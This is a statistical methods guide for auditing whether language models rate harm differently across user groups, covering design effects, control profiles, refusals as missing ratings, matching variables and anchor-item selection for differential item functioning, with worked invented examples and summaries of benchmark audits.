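Asking one model the same question a thousand times doesn't give the evaluator a thousand respondents. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this mistake pseudoreplication, which means counting observations that depend on one another as if they were independent. The usual correction divides the number of observations by the design effect:

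design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster, and the correlation is between two observations from the same cluster.

In an invented example, an evaluator collects 200 runs for users aged 75, 20 from each of ten models, and two runs from the same model correlate at 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.6 = 12.4, so the 200 runs carry as much information about the average rating as about 16.1 independent runs. Increasing the total to 1,000, with 100 runs per model, raises that number only to 16.6. Spreading the original 200 runs across twenty models, with ten runs each, would raise it to about 31. One model never counts for more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent runs, however often the evaluator repeats the question.

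Real correlations can be this high. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same items ten times each. On one benchmark, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Less information is lost when the cluster is a prompt that several models answer. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, reports a correlation of 0.171 for 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Those responses carried as much information as about 1,716 independent ones, so the published confidence intervals were 2.3 times too narrow, although the main effects kept their direction.

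Different models aren't independent respondents either. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judged the same software packages, and their combined answers were equivalent to about 1.6 independent judgments. Models from the same developer are likely to be especially similar. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that larger and smaller models in a family share training data and later training methods. Six versions of Claude are therefore better treated as one cluster than as six independent respondents.

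The loss is often less serious for a comparison between groups. If the same ten models rate the replies for users aged 35 and 75, each model's general strictness cancels out when the evaluator subtracts its ratings for one age from its ratings for the other. The models can still differ in how they react to age, so the evaluator should calculate one gap per model and analyse the ten gaps.

Many evaluators want to know about only one model, the one they plan to deploy. Their clusters are then the wordings, names or conversations that indicate the user's group. A thousand runs with the name "Fatima" give strong evidence of how the model responds to that name, but much weaker evidence of how it responds to Muslim users.

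### Control conditions

If ratings differ between a run with a profile and a control run without one, the cause could be the user's age or the presence of a profile. In Weeber and colleagues' study, adding any cue lowered the models' agreement with the crowd's verdict on personal disputes, by up to seven percentage points. The evaluator therefore needs a second control, a profile with an irrelevant attribute, such as a user with a blue front door. If mentioning the front door raises the ratings as much as mentioning old age does, the model is probably reacting to the presence of a profile.

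The run without a profile may not be neutral either. When the prompt contained no cue, two of the three models in Tonneau and colleagues' study guessed that nearly every user was White. Comparing "Black" with "no profile" could therefore amount to comparing Black users with White users.

Each profile should also have several wordings, each used with every group. If "the user is 75 years old" is compared with "a young professional of 35", the evaluator can't separate age from occupation. Paraphrases of the *items* need more care. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that near-duplicates break the assumption behind the item curve that two ratings are unrelated once the latent trait is known. Five versions of the sleeping-pill advice would also count five times in the score used for matching. It is better to average them into one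 item.

Finally, the set needs items whose harm should not vary, taken from the rows marked "same" in the expectation table. Some of these should be harmful, because a profile might leave the rating of opening hours at 1 and still raise the ratings of anything slightly risky. One example is advice to email a bank password to a stranger, which is a bad idea whether the user is 35 or 75.

### Scales, refusals and missing ratings

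A yes/no rating is easy to analyse but discards information. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) estimates that an item with L ordered categories can carry up to L − 1 times the information of a yes/no item, so a five-point scale could be worth up to four yes/no questions. That holds only if the categories mean something to the rater, and models don't always use the steps of a scale in order. Because yes/no answers can't be turned into five-point ratings afterwards, a cautious evaluator can collect five-point ratings and decide beforehand how to merge the categories if the model misuses them.

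Some ratings will be missing because the model refuses to give them, and these refusals are rarely random. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusals varied with the design of the prompt, the persona and the group under discussion. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes earlier work in which models withheld information more often from users whose biographies marked them as vulnerable. Refusals also vary with the type of text. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' study, Kimi K2.6 refused to guess the user's demographics for 530 of 8,011 conversations, mostly controversial ones.

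In an invented example, a model would rate the harm of a reply as 2 in 60 runs and 4 in 40 runs for each of two groups, an average of 2.8. But for the second group, it refuses to answer in half of the runs where it would have said 4. The remaining 80 ratings average 2.5, so the reply looks less harmful for the group where the model refuses more often.

The evaluator should record refusals as a separate outcome and compare refusal rates between groups before looking at averages. They can then calculate the averages twice, replacing each refusal first with the lowest rating and then with the highest. In the example, this puts the second group's average between 2.2 and 3.0, a range that includes the true average of 2.8. If a conclusion holds in both calculations, the missing ratings would not change it. Counting every refusal as "very harmful" is riskier, because the model may be refusing to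 discuss the group rather than objecting to the text.

### How many runs and items

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect. In an earlier invented example, a shift of 0.6 in log odds raised the flag rate from 50% to 65% among matched runs. A simple test at the 5% level needs about 170 independent runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift. Detecting a shift half that size takes about 700 per group. If the evaluator tests 20 items and tightens the threshold to 0.25% to avoid false alarms, detecting the original shift takes about 320. These figures are minimums because real runs also vary on the latent trait, and those that flag nearly everything or nearly nothing add little information.

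These numbers are also for independent runs. For a claim about one model, with two runs per wording and a correlation of 0.5 between them, matching 170 independent runs would take about 130 wordings per group. More repeats of each wording soon add little. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of correlated judgments that match a given number of independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 81 judgments from one cluster are equivalent to nine independent ones, and adding more judgments from that cluster can never make them equivalent to ten.

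Claims about models in general are harder to support because few models are unrelated. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, could compare only 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. Using the same models under both profiles helps, as explained above, but an evaluator with a dozen models should look for large differences or limit the claim to the models tested.

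The evaluator can match runs more accurately with more items. Suppose the ratings of any two items correlate at 0.2 across runs. By the Spearman-Brown formula from test theory, about 56% of the variation in a five-item total then reflects real differences between runs, compared with 83% for 20 items and 91% for 40. With five items, the evaluator would often match runs that got the same score by chance. Twenty or more items are a sensible start, but variety matters as much as the count. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), prompts built from a few templates carry less information than their number suggests.

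A pilot with a few models and wordings will show whether the assumed correlations are roughly right, and it takes little work compared with fixing the study later if they are wrong.

### Signs of a bad design

Some faults are visible before anyone runs a DIF test, in the evaluator's own data or in a published study:

- The study reports the number of responses but not how many models, wordings, names or conversations produced them.
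- One group's profile says more than the other's. "A retired nurse of 75 who lives alone" has a job, a household and perhaps some medical knowledge, while "a user of 35" has only an age.
- Nearly all the ratings are 1, or nearly all are 5. A reply that already gets the top rating at 35 can't get a higher one at 75, so equal ratings there are no evidence of equal treatment.
- The researchers tried several cues and reported only the one that produced a gap, or only the one that didn't.
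- Two halves of the same group differ. The evaluator can split the wordings for users of 35 at random and test the halves as if they were two groups. At the 5% level, about one item in twenty should show a difference by chance. If six or seven do, the analysis is probably treating related runs as independent, and it would find "bias" between any two groups.

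## Choosing what to match on

Once the ratings are collected, the evaluator has to decide which runs are comparable, using a score called the matching variable. Without matching, a difference between the runs can be mistaken for a difference in the item.

On the item curve from the first section, a run flags the item 18% of the time at θ = −0.5, 50% at θ = 0.5 and 82% at θ = 1.5. In an invented data set, half of the runs for users aged 35 are at −0.5 and half at 0.5, while the runs for users aged 75 are split evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The overall flag rates are 34% for age 35 and 66% for age 75, although the item works identically for both ages. At 0.5, the only level both groups share, both rates are 50%. The runs at −0.5 and 1.5 have no counterpart in the other group, so they can't be used in the comparison.

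Nobody can observe θ directly, so the evaluator needs a substitute. There are five main candidates:

| Matching variable | Where it comes from | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| total score | flags on all the items | the items measure one thing, equally strongly, and few have DIF |
| rest score | flags on all the items except the one under test | the same, and enough items to come close to θ |
| estimated latent trait | item curves fitted to the ratings | the curves have the right shape and the anchor items are sound |
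| score on separate items | extra items rated under the same profile | these items measure the same construct and work alike in both groups |
| outside raters' score | people who rate the same texts | these people apply one standard to both groups |

### Total scores and rest scores

A total score makes sense only if the items measure one thing, and whether they do depends partly on who takes the test. Ackerman and Ma (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, give the example of a mathematics test with story problems written for fourth graders. The test measures both reading and mathematics among fourth graders who read poorly, but mostly mathematics among fifth graders who read well. Similarly, a set of items might measure one tendency in one collection of models and two in another.

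The items in the score also have to be free of DIF. Suppose describing the user as Muslim adds two flags on items about religion. A run for a Muslim user then has a higher total than an equally cautious run for a user with no religion. If the evaluator matches on the total, the runs for Muslim users will be less cautious than the runs they are matched with, and items without DIF will appear to be flagged less often for Muslims. A rest score removes the influence of the item under test, but as Wallin and Huang point out, it leaves in any other items with DIF. Removing items identified as having DIF from the score step by step can help if the remaining ones are free of it.

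Even with sound items, the total score is fully adequate only under the Rasch model, in which every item has the same discrimination a. Two items are enough to see why. Among runs that flag exactly one of them, the odds that it is item 1 rather than item 2 are

exp(a₁θ + d₁) / exp(a₂θ + d₂) = exp((a₁ − a₂)θ + d₁ − d₂)

If the discriminations a₁ and a₂ are equal, θ drops out of the formula. Two runs with the same total are then equally likely to have flagged item 1, however much their θ differs. Statisticians call such a total sufficient, because once it is known, the individual ratings add no information about θ. If the discriminations differ, θ stays in the formula, and a group with a higher average θ will flag the item with the higher discrimination more often at the same total.

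The table shows how often runs flag item 1 when both intercepts are zero and the two groups are at θ = 0.5 and θ = 1.5. The values are invented, and neither item has DIF.

| Discriminations of items 1 and 2 | Runs compared | Group at 0.5 | Group at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | one flag in total | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 and 1 | one flag in total | 56% | 68% |
| 1 and 1 | item 2 flagged (rest score) | 62% | 82% |

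The last row shows a drawback of the rest score, which creates a gap even under the Rasch model. One other item measures θ poorly, so the groups still differ in θ after matching. With 20 or 40 other items, the gap would be much smaller. Ackerman and Ma explain that the Mantel-Haenszel method avoids this problem by including the item under test in the score. SIBTEST, which compares average ratings at each score, leaves the item out and applies a statistical correction instead. On a test of more than about 40 items, a single item has little influence on the score.

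Safety benchmarks don't fit the Rasch model well. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item curves to the answers of up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. Discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight. However, equal discriminations still scored better on seven benchmarks under the BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily. An evaluator with few runs may therefore do better with a simple total, even though it wrongly assumes equal discriminations.

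### Estimated traits, separate items and outside raters

An estimated latent trait gives more weight to items with steeper curves. It also stays on one scale when runs cover different items, which helps if the model refused to rate some of them. But the curves are hard to estimate from a small sample. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the 25 items with the steepest curves in one half of their models, then refitted the curves on the other half. On HarmBench, a set of requests meant to elicit harmful answers, these items kept only 38% of their steepness. With mild assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, they kept 76%. An evaluator with a few dozen runs should use similar assumptions or match on the total.

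Matching on a separate set of items keeps the item being tested out of its own matching variable, but the choice of set changes what the comparison tests. The sleeping pill's extra risk in old age is visible only in comparison with items that don't share it. Matching on other sedatives tests whether the model treats this pill differently from similar drugs, while a mixed set tests for a difference from advice in general.

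Outside raters can score a text but not how readily a run flags things in general, so their scores suit the layout that measures each text paired with its reader. Doctors could rate how dangerous each piece of advice is to a reader of 35 and to a reader of 75. The evaluator would then compare the model's ratings of advice that the doctors consider equally dangerous. Matching on the doctors' ratings accounts for the real effect of age before the comparison, which none of the other four candidates can guarantee. But if the doctors exaggerate the risks to older people, a model that exaggerates them equally will look unbiased.

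People and models may also use the same rating form differently. In their study of hate-speech ratings, Sachdeva and Boudol added a term that shows whether a model is more severe on a given question than its general severity predicts. The largest disagreements with human raters suggested that models took the questions about extreme content more literally but applied the overall label "hate speech" more broadly.

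Other language models are a poor substitute for human raters when choosing texts to match. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge the same responses. Their judgments were fairly close on violence and crime. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, but the other judges did not do the same. Matching on Haiku's scores would therefore select different texts for comparison than matching on another judge's scores.

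### How an incomplete score creates false DIF

If harm has several parts, two runs can have the same total for different reasons. Let θ now stand for all of a run's relevant tendencies, such as its readiness to flag physical danger and its readiness to flag offensive language. Let S be the single score used for matching. For an item that works identically in every group, Wallin and Huang give the flag rate at a score of s in group g as

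P(flag | S = s, group g) = ∫ P(flag | θ) f(θ | S = s, group g) dθ

A group's chance of a flag at score s is a weighted average of the chances for every combination of tendencies that a run with that score could have. The weights, f, are how common each combination is among the group's runs with that score. Each combination has the same chance of a flag in both groups, but the weights may differ, and then the averages can differ too. This gap is false DIF, and it would disappear if the evaluator matched on all the tendencies.

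In an invented example, runs for users aged 35 have a level of 0 on physical danger and 1 on offensiveness, while runs for users aged 75 have a level of 1 on physical danger and 0 on offensiveness. Both groups average 0.5, so an evaluator who matches on the average treats them as equal. Suppose the log odds of flagging the ladder tip equal the run's level on physical danger. The flag rate is then exp(0)/(1 + exp(0)), or 50%, at age 35, and exp(1)/(1 + exp(1)), or 73%, at age 75.

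The evaluator would flag the ladder tip for DIF, although the same formula holds at both ages. Any runs for 35-year-old users that are at 1 on physical danger also flag the tip 73% of the time, so the gap disappears when the evaluator matches on physical danger. An item that depends only on offensiveness would show the opposite gap, 73% at 35 and 50% at 75. When items of one kind show DIF in one direction and items of another kind show it in the other, an incomplete matching variable is a likely cause.

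The model in this example is still more cautious about physical danger when the user is 75. The evaluator should treat this as a general shift and check it against the expectation table.

Ackerman and Ma describe a simulation of the same problem with 30 items, ranging from ones that needed only one skill to ones that needed only another. Each group was stronger on a different skill by two standard deviations, which is an extreme gap. None of the items worked differently for the two groups. When the researchers matched on the number of correct answers, the tests flagged 18 of the 30 items every time. The unflagged items needed both skills about equally. When the researchers matched on both skills, the tests flagged none, but this matching used the true skill levels, which a real evaluator never has.

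Chen and Jin (2018), in *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data*, simulated a more realistic case. One group was half a standard deviation ahead on one skill and half a standard deviation behind on the other, and the matching variables came from simulated answers to 20 items. For an item that needed one skill, matching on the total score produced a false-flag rate far above the intended 5%, and larger samples raised it further. Matching on two subscores, one for each skill, kept the rate near 5%. For an item that needed both skills, the total score worked about as well as the two subscores together, but either subscore alone did badly.

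An incomplete score can also hide real DIF, because a false gap in one direction can cancel a real gap in the other. Chen and Jin gave one item moderate real DIF. With 1,000 people per group, matching on both subscores detected it about 70% of the time. When the groups differed in skill, matching on the total score detected it at most 27% of the time.

### The HarmBench audit

An audit from October 2026, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, shows how much the matching variable can matter with real language models. The statistical problem is the same, but the audit isn't direct evidence about harm ratings because its groups are developers (OpenAI and Anthropic), not users, and its items record whether a model refused a harmful request.

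The researchers wanted to know whether a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is one measurable attribute. They took their data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that combines several safety benchmarks. Nearly every model passed nearly every item on three of the four relevant benchmarks, so the researchers used only the fourth, HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67%. Their data covered 81 models and 398 items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models had scored each response, and the researchers counted it as a pass only if both gave it a perfect score.

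They first looked at which items the same models tended to pass. If one tendency explained the pattern, only one component of the correlations between items should have been larger than in random data, but several were. They then hid a fifth of the responses, fitted statistical models with different numbers of dimensions to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. The usual measure of error is log-loss, which is 0.69 when every prediction is 50%. The last column converts it into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the predictions gave to the actual responses.

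| Model | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| one dimension, discriminations vary | 0.470 | 63% |
| one dimension, equal discriminations | 0.330 | 72% |
| one dimension, with a minimum pass rate for each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| three dimensions: direct, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| seven dimensions, by subject | 0.255 | 77% |

The researchers preferred three dimensions to seven because three predicted almost as well with far fewer parameters. Scores on direct and contextual requests were fairly closely correlated, at 0.79. Scores on the copyright items correlated less with the other two, at 0.45 and 0.60, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the model has memorised it. Even without the copyright items, two dimensions predicted better than one in all five random splits of the data, with an average log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293.

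The differential item functioning (DIF) tests compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of similar refusal ability. The main test was Mantel-Haenszel with three ability bands, and logistic regression was the check on it. The threshold was set by simulating 5,000 data sets without DIF, so that each set of items tested together had a 5% chance of producing any false flags.

| Matching on | Mantel-Haenszel flags | Logistic regression flags |
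|---|---|---|
| one overall score | 13 | 17 |
| three scores, by type of request | 1 | 2 |
| seven scores, by subject | 2 | 5 |

With three scores, the two methods flagged different items. Mantel-Haenszel flagged one contextual request, and logistic regression flagged two direct requests. With seven scores, most of the remaining flags were on items about cybercrime.

According to the audit, it would be a mistake to conclude that 12 of the 13 original flags were false, because each narrower score comes from the same items it is used to test and so can absorb real differences between developers. For example, if Anthropic had trained its models to be especially strict about contextual requests, their contextual scores would rise, and matching on those scores would remove the difference the evaluator was looking for.

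Some differences also seem to have remained after matching on three scores. Under a looser threshold, which should flag about 5% of sound items, Mantel-Haenszel flagged 94 items when matching on one score and 50 when matching on three, compared with about 20 expected by chance. However, models from one developer are not independent, which may have inflated the original count of 13. The audit therefore shows that the flags depend heavily on the matching variable, but not how many of them were false.

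The same audit compared models available only through their developers' services with open-weight models. Their average pass rates were 78% and 51%, respectively, but the tests flagged no items at the stricter threshold, whichever scores the researchers used.

### How far safety is one dimension

HarmBench is only one benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether a single dimension could summarise eight benchmarks, using the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two factors 69% and three factors 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

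Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01, but its correlation with contextual harm was 0.65. The evidence against a single dimension is strong, but it is less clear whether there are two or three, because different statistical criteria gave different numbers. The contextual harm factor is based on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. These are also the only two that the researchers scored by searching the answers for fixed phrases, so part of that factor may come from the scoring method.

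A total score can also combine items that strictness affects in opposite ways. HarmBench rewards refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A strict model tends to do well on the first and badly on the second, so adding the two scores cancels much of the effect of strictness. For harm ratings, the evaluator should compute the matching score by counting flags rather than correct answers. Otherwise, a cautious run would gain points on harmful items and lose them on harmless ones.

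These factors describe differences between models. Runs of one model under different user profiles might differ on other dimensions, such as physical danger and offence, so the evaluator still has to check which dimensions apply in their own data.

### A rule for choosing and reporting

The matching variable should cover every part of the construct that the item might depend on, and nothing outside the construct. If the construct is one kind of harm and the items behave like measures of one thing, the evaluator can reasonably match on the total score, including the item under test. If the construct includes several kinds of harm, the evaluator should compute a subscore for each and match on all of them together. When an item measures two kinds of harm, Chen and Jin count it in both subscores.

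The evaluator shouldn't match on a tendency that isn't part of the construct, such as how readily a run flags anything that mentions Islam. After such matching, runs for Muslim users and for users with no religion might flag the mosque's opening hours equally often, because the matching has removed the bias the item was meant to reveal.

Splitting a short item set into two subscores makes the matching less accurate, unless the items within each half are more closely related than the items in the full set. Under the assumptions of the previous section, 83% of the variation in a 20-item score reflects real differences between runs, compared with 71% for a 10-item score. Sorting runs into boxes also becomes impractical, since eight levels on each of two subscores make 64 boxes. Logistic regression can include both subscores without boxes.

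The evaluator should choose a main matching variable before looking at the flags, then repeat the analysis with at least one other defensible choice. Wallin and Huang recommend reporting how much the results change instead of keeping only the version that fits best. The changes can be very large. In *Differential item functioning between English, German, and Spanish PROMIS® physical function ceiling items*, 272 DIF analyses of one health questionnaire flagged anywhere from none to all 35 items. Much of that range came from varying the statistical criterion for flagging an item, so the evaluator should keep the criterion fixed when comparing matching variables.

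A report on harm ratings might include a table like this one, with invented gaps in log odds:

| Item | Groups | Matched on total score | Matched on danger and offensiveness subscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ladder tip | 75 and 35 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| sleeping pill | 75 and 35 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| mosque hours | Muslim and no religion | +1.1 | +1.1 |

The report should also give the difference between groups on each subscore, because matching on a subscore can hide a real difference, as in the HarmBench audit. The ladder tip's gap nearly disappears when the evaluator matches on the subscores. If runs for 75-year-old users also have higher danger subscores, the tip's gap is probably part of a general increase in caution about physical danger, and the expectation table should include whether that increase is justified. The increase for the sleeping pill is larger than the general increase explains,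 as expected in the table. The gap for the mosque hours is the same under both matching choices, and the table lists no reason for it.

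## Choosing anchor items

The matching scores in the previous section already depend on anchor items. As Wallin and Huang point out, an evaluator who matches runs on their total score in effect uses every item as an anchor. An evaluator who estimates the latent trait has to choose the anchors. A bad choice can make sound items appear to have differential item functioning (DIF) and hide it in others, and the evaluator can't detect the mistake from the ratings.

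### Why the ratings can't fix the scale

Suppose the ratings are yes/no and all DIF is uniform. For a focal-group run at θ, the log odds of flagging an item are

aθ + d + δ

where δ is the item's shift for that group. Now add some number c to the trait of every focal-group run, and subtract a × c from every item's shift. The log odds become

a(θ + c) + d + (δ − ac) = aθ + d + δ

The added and subtracted ac cancel, so every run flags every item with the same probability as before. The two descriptions predict exactly the same ratings, so collecting more ratings won't show which is correct. If the model flags more replies for 75-year-old users, it may have become more cautious in general, or each item may have shifted separately.

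Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that, with three or more items and very large groups, the scale's zero point is the only ambiguity in the uniform model. If slopes can also differ between groups, the evaluator has to fix both the zero point and the unit of the scale.

Fixing an anchor's shift at zero removes the ambiguity because it leaves only one possible value of c. But the algebra also gives a single value when the anchor's true shift isn't zero. Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five items whose discriminations all equal 1. The shifts below are theirs, and the item names are invented to fit a comparison of users aged 75 with users aged 35.

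| | True value | Value with the sleeping pill as anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Email a bank password to a stranger | 0 | −0.8 |
| Buy a used car without an inspection | 0 | −0.8 |
| Leave a bicycle unlocked in town | 0 | −0.8 |
| Ladder tip | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Sleeping pill | 0.8 | 0 |
| General shift for users of 75 | 0 | +0.8 |

The last column fits the ratings perfectly, but it wrongly implies that the model is too relaxed about passwords, cars and bicycles when the user is old, and that it treats the pill the same at both ages.

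An anchor item must have no DIF, benign or adverse, so the candidates are the rows marked "same" in the expectation table. The pill item doesn't qualify, even though its shift is legitimate according to the table.

### The median rule

If nobody knows which items are sound, the evaluator can choose the c that minimises the total size of the item shifts. With equal discriminations, this total is the sum of |δ − c| over all items, and the median of the shifts always minimises it. In the example, the sum is 1.4 at c = 0, 2.0 at c = 0.6 and 2.6 at c = 0.8. Starting from the wrong column gives the same answer, because its median is −0.8 and subtracting that from each shift recovers the true values.

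The rule succeeds here because three of the five items have no DIF. If the bicycle item's true shift were 0.5, the median would also be 0.5, and the rule would return −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The two items without DIF would then appear to have the most. So the median rule still assumes that the median shift is zero, which is true if more than half of the items have no DIF or if the upward and downward shifts balance.

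When discriminations differ, the rule uses a weighted median of δ/a, with a as the weight. Chen and colleagues show that it is then certain to find the true scale if the share of sound items is greater than

ρ / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the largest discrimination divided by the smallest. The share is one half when all discriminations are equal and two thirds when ρ is 2. In the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, discriminations varied about tenfold, which would put it at 91%. The rule can still work below that share, especially if shifts go in both directions, but it has no guarantee.

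### Letting the ratings choose the anchors

The simplest automatic method tests each item against all the others. In the five-item example, the four items other than the password advice have an average shift of 0.35, so the password advice would seem to have a shift of −0.35 instead of 0. The pill's shift would shrink from 0.8 to 0.65. These errors vanish if upward and downward shifts cancel, but shifts in harm ratings often won't, since old age makes many things more dangerous and few things safer.

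*Anchor methods for DIF detection* (Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl, 2013) uses data from a quiz run by the German magazine *Der Spiegel* to compare people who had finished school in the state of Hesse with people from the rest of Germany on four politics questions. One question asked where Hesse is on a map, which was easier for people who had gone to school there. The researchers tested a question about the German constitution for DIF using different anchors. They found no significant DIF when the anchor was a question about elections (p = 0.33), but strong evidence of DIF when the anchor was the map question or all three other questions (p < 0.001 both times).

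Stepwise removal is meant to fix this. The evaluator tests each item against all the others, drops the flagged ones from the anchor, and repeats the tests until the anchor stops changing. But the first round uses the contaminated anchor. In the five-item example, the apparent shifts in that round are −0.35 for the three sound items, 0.4 for the ladder tip and 0.65 for the pill. If there are only enough runs to detect the pill's shift, the procedure drops the pill, and the ladder tip's apparent shift then rises to 0.6. With enough runs to detect a shift of 0.35, the procedure flags all five items at once. More data can therefore make this method worse, and the anchor may still be bad when it stops changing.

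Other methods rank the items and keep the best as anchors. In Woods's 2009 method, the evaluator tests each item against all the others and picks those with the smallest test statistics, often four of them. This ranking has the same problem, because the other items may include biased ones. *Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which 40% of the items favoured one group. Tests with four anchors chosen this way wrongly flagged up to 25% of the unbiased items, instead of the intended 5%.

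Testing each item separately against every other item works better. An item without DIF is consistent with all the other items without DIF, which should be the majority, while an item with DIF is consistent only with items that happen to have a similar shift. Forward selection starts with the best-ranked item and keeps adding the next one while the anchor has fewer items than the number that currently show no DIF.

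Kopf and colleagues compared these methods on simulated 40-item tests. In the hardest case, 45% of the items favoured the same group. With 1,500 people per group, the methods wrongly flagged these shares of the sound items:

| Method | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|
| Stepwise removal | 31% |
| Forward selection, items ranked against all the others | 57% |
| Forward selection, items ranked against one other item at a time | 6% |

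The last method did worse in smaller samples, where its rate reached 24%. Even with 1,500 people per group, its anchor contained at least one bad item in 26% of the data sets. The share of bad items in the anchor mattered more than whether it contained any.

This ranking counted significant results, which depend heavily on sample size. *Anchor Selection Strategies for DIF Analysis* (Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl, 2015) therefore replaced the usual 5% cutoff with one taken from the data. The method averages each item's p-values from the one-at-a-time tests and uses the median of these averages as the cutoff. The best anchors are the items with the most p-values above it. When 40% of the items favoured one group, this method's false alarms fell as the sample grew, while those of the older methods were high and sometimes rose.

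All of these methods need a lot of data. Kopf and colleagues cite earlier simulations with 250 people per group. In the hardest settings, ranking items against all the others found a fully sound anchor only 13% of the time, and adding stepwise removal raised this to 17%. An evaluator with a dozen models and a few wordings has far fewer than 250 independent runs, so automatic selection should be used to check anchors chosen by content, not to replace them.

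### Estimating shifts without naming anchors

Penalised estimation fits all the item shifts at once but charges for each one. It minimises

−log-likelihood + λ × (sum of |δ|)

A large enough λ pushes small shifts to exactly zero, and the items with those shifts in effect become the anchors. The result depends on λ, and statisticians don't agree on how to choose it. The penalty also shrinks the real shifts. If DIF is widespread, the set of shifts with the smallest penalty may not be the true one.

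Chen and colleagues' minimum-L1 method applies the median rule to estimated shifts. The evaluator first fits the model with one item's shift set to zero. This can be any item, whether or not it is sound. The evaluator then finds the c that minimises the sum of |δ − ac| across the items and subtracts ac from each estimated shift.

To get confidence intervals, the evaluator simulates many sets of estimates with the same sampling error as the real ones and recalculates c for each set, so the intervals include uncertainty about the scale. The journal version, *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2023), reports simulations with 25 items and 500 or 1,000 people in total. The share of false discoveries stayed below its target whether 5, 10 or 14 of the items had DIF. However, the simulated shifts always met the method's condition, so these results don't show how well the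 method works when the condition fails.

The method also extends to ordinal ratings and to several groups. With several groups, the items suitable as anchors can differ between groups. For example, the sleeping pill is a bad anchor for comparing ages but a possible one for comparing Muslim users with users of no religion.

In one simulation by Strobl and colleagues, 60% of the items had equal DIF in favour of one group, and most methods treated those items as the ones free of DIF. Suppose six of ten harm items are about physical danger and their ratings all rise by 0.6 for users aged 75, while the other four are about money and their ratings don't change. The median rule gives a general shift of 0.6 and a shift of −0.6 on each money item, which fits the data as well as the original description does.

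They try every plausible c and plot how unequally the DIF is spread over the items, using the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality. The index is high when a few items have nearly all the DIF. In the ten-item example, the plot should have one peak at the c that aligns the danger items across the groups and another at the c that aligns the money items. An evaluator can then choose between the peaks based on the items' content. Here the money items are the better anchors, provided the sums at stake are the same and matter equally to both age groups.

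### Comparing items in pairs

When discriminations are equal, comparing two items' shifts requires no anchor, because changing c moves every item's shift by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. In the table above, the pill's shift exceeds the password advice's by 0.8 in both columns, and the ladder tip's by 0.2. When discriminations are unequal, the difference in δ/a stays the same instead.

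An evaluator can therefore say that the model's rating of the pill rises more with the user's age than its rating of the password advice does, without deciding which of the two items is sound. That may be enough if the expectation table predicts this contrast. The mosque's opening hours pair naturally with a museum's, rated for the same Muslim and non-religious users. A gap between these two items would be hard to explain by danger. But if the model raised both ratings equally for Muslim users, the comparison would not reveal the increase.

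### How many anchors

Researchers often use four anchors, and simple arithmetic suggests this is because adding more reduces error only slightly. If every item's shift has the same random error and the errors are independent, comparing an item with the average of k anchors multiplies its error by the square root of 1 + 1/k. This factor is 1.41 with one anchor, 1.12 with four and 1.05 with ten.

Using more anchor items reduces the effect of a single bad one. If one anchor has a shift of 0.8 and the others have none, the scale moves by 0.8 with one anchor, 0.2 with four and 0.08 with ten. However, the evaluator may have to accept weaker candidates to reach ten, so four to eight well-justified anchors are probably better than twenty doubtful ones.

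### Choosing and testing on the same ratings

If an evaluator picks the items with the least apparent DIF as anchors and then uses the same ratings to test the rest, the results will look more certain than they are. Some of the anchors will have shown little DIF only by chance, but the usual p-values and confidence intervals are calculated as if the evaluator had known the anchors in advance.

Choosing anchors by content before collecting the ratings avoids this problem, and the minimum-L1 intervals allow for it if the method's condition holds. The evaluator can also choose anchors with one half of the data and test with the other. The halves should contain different models, or different wordings if the claim concerns only one model. Runs of the same model in both halves will share the same quirks.

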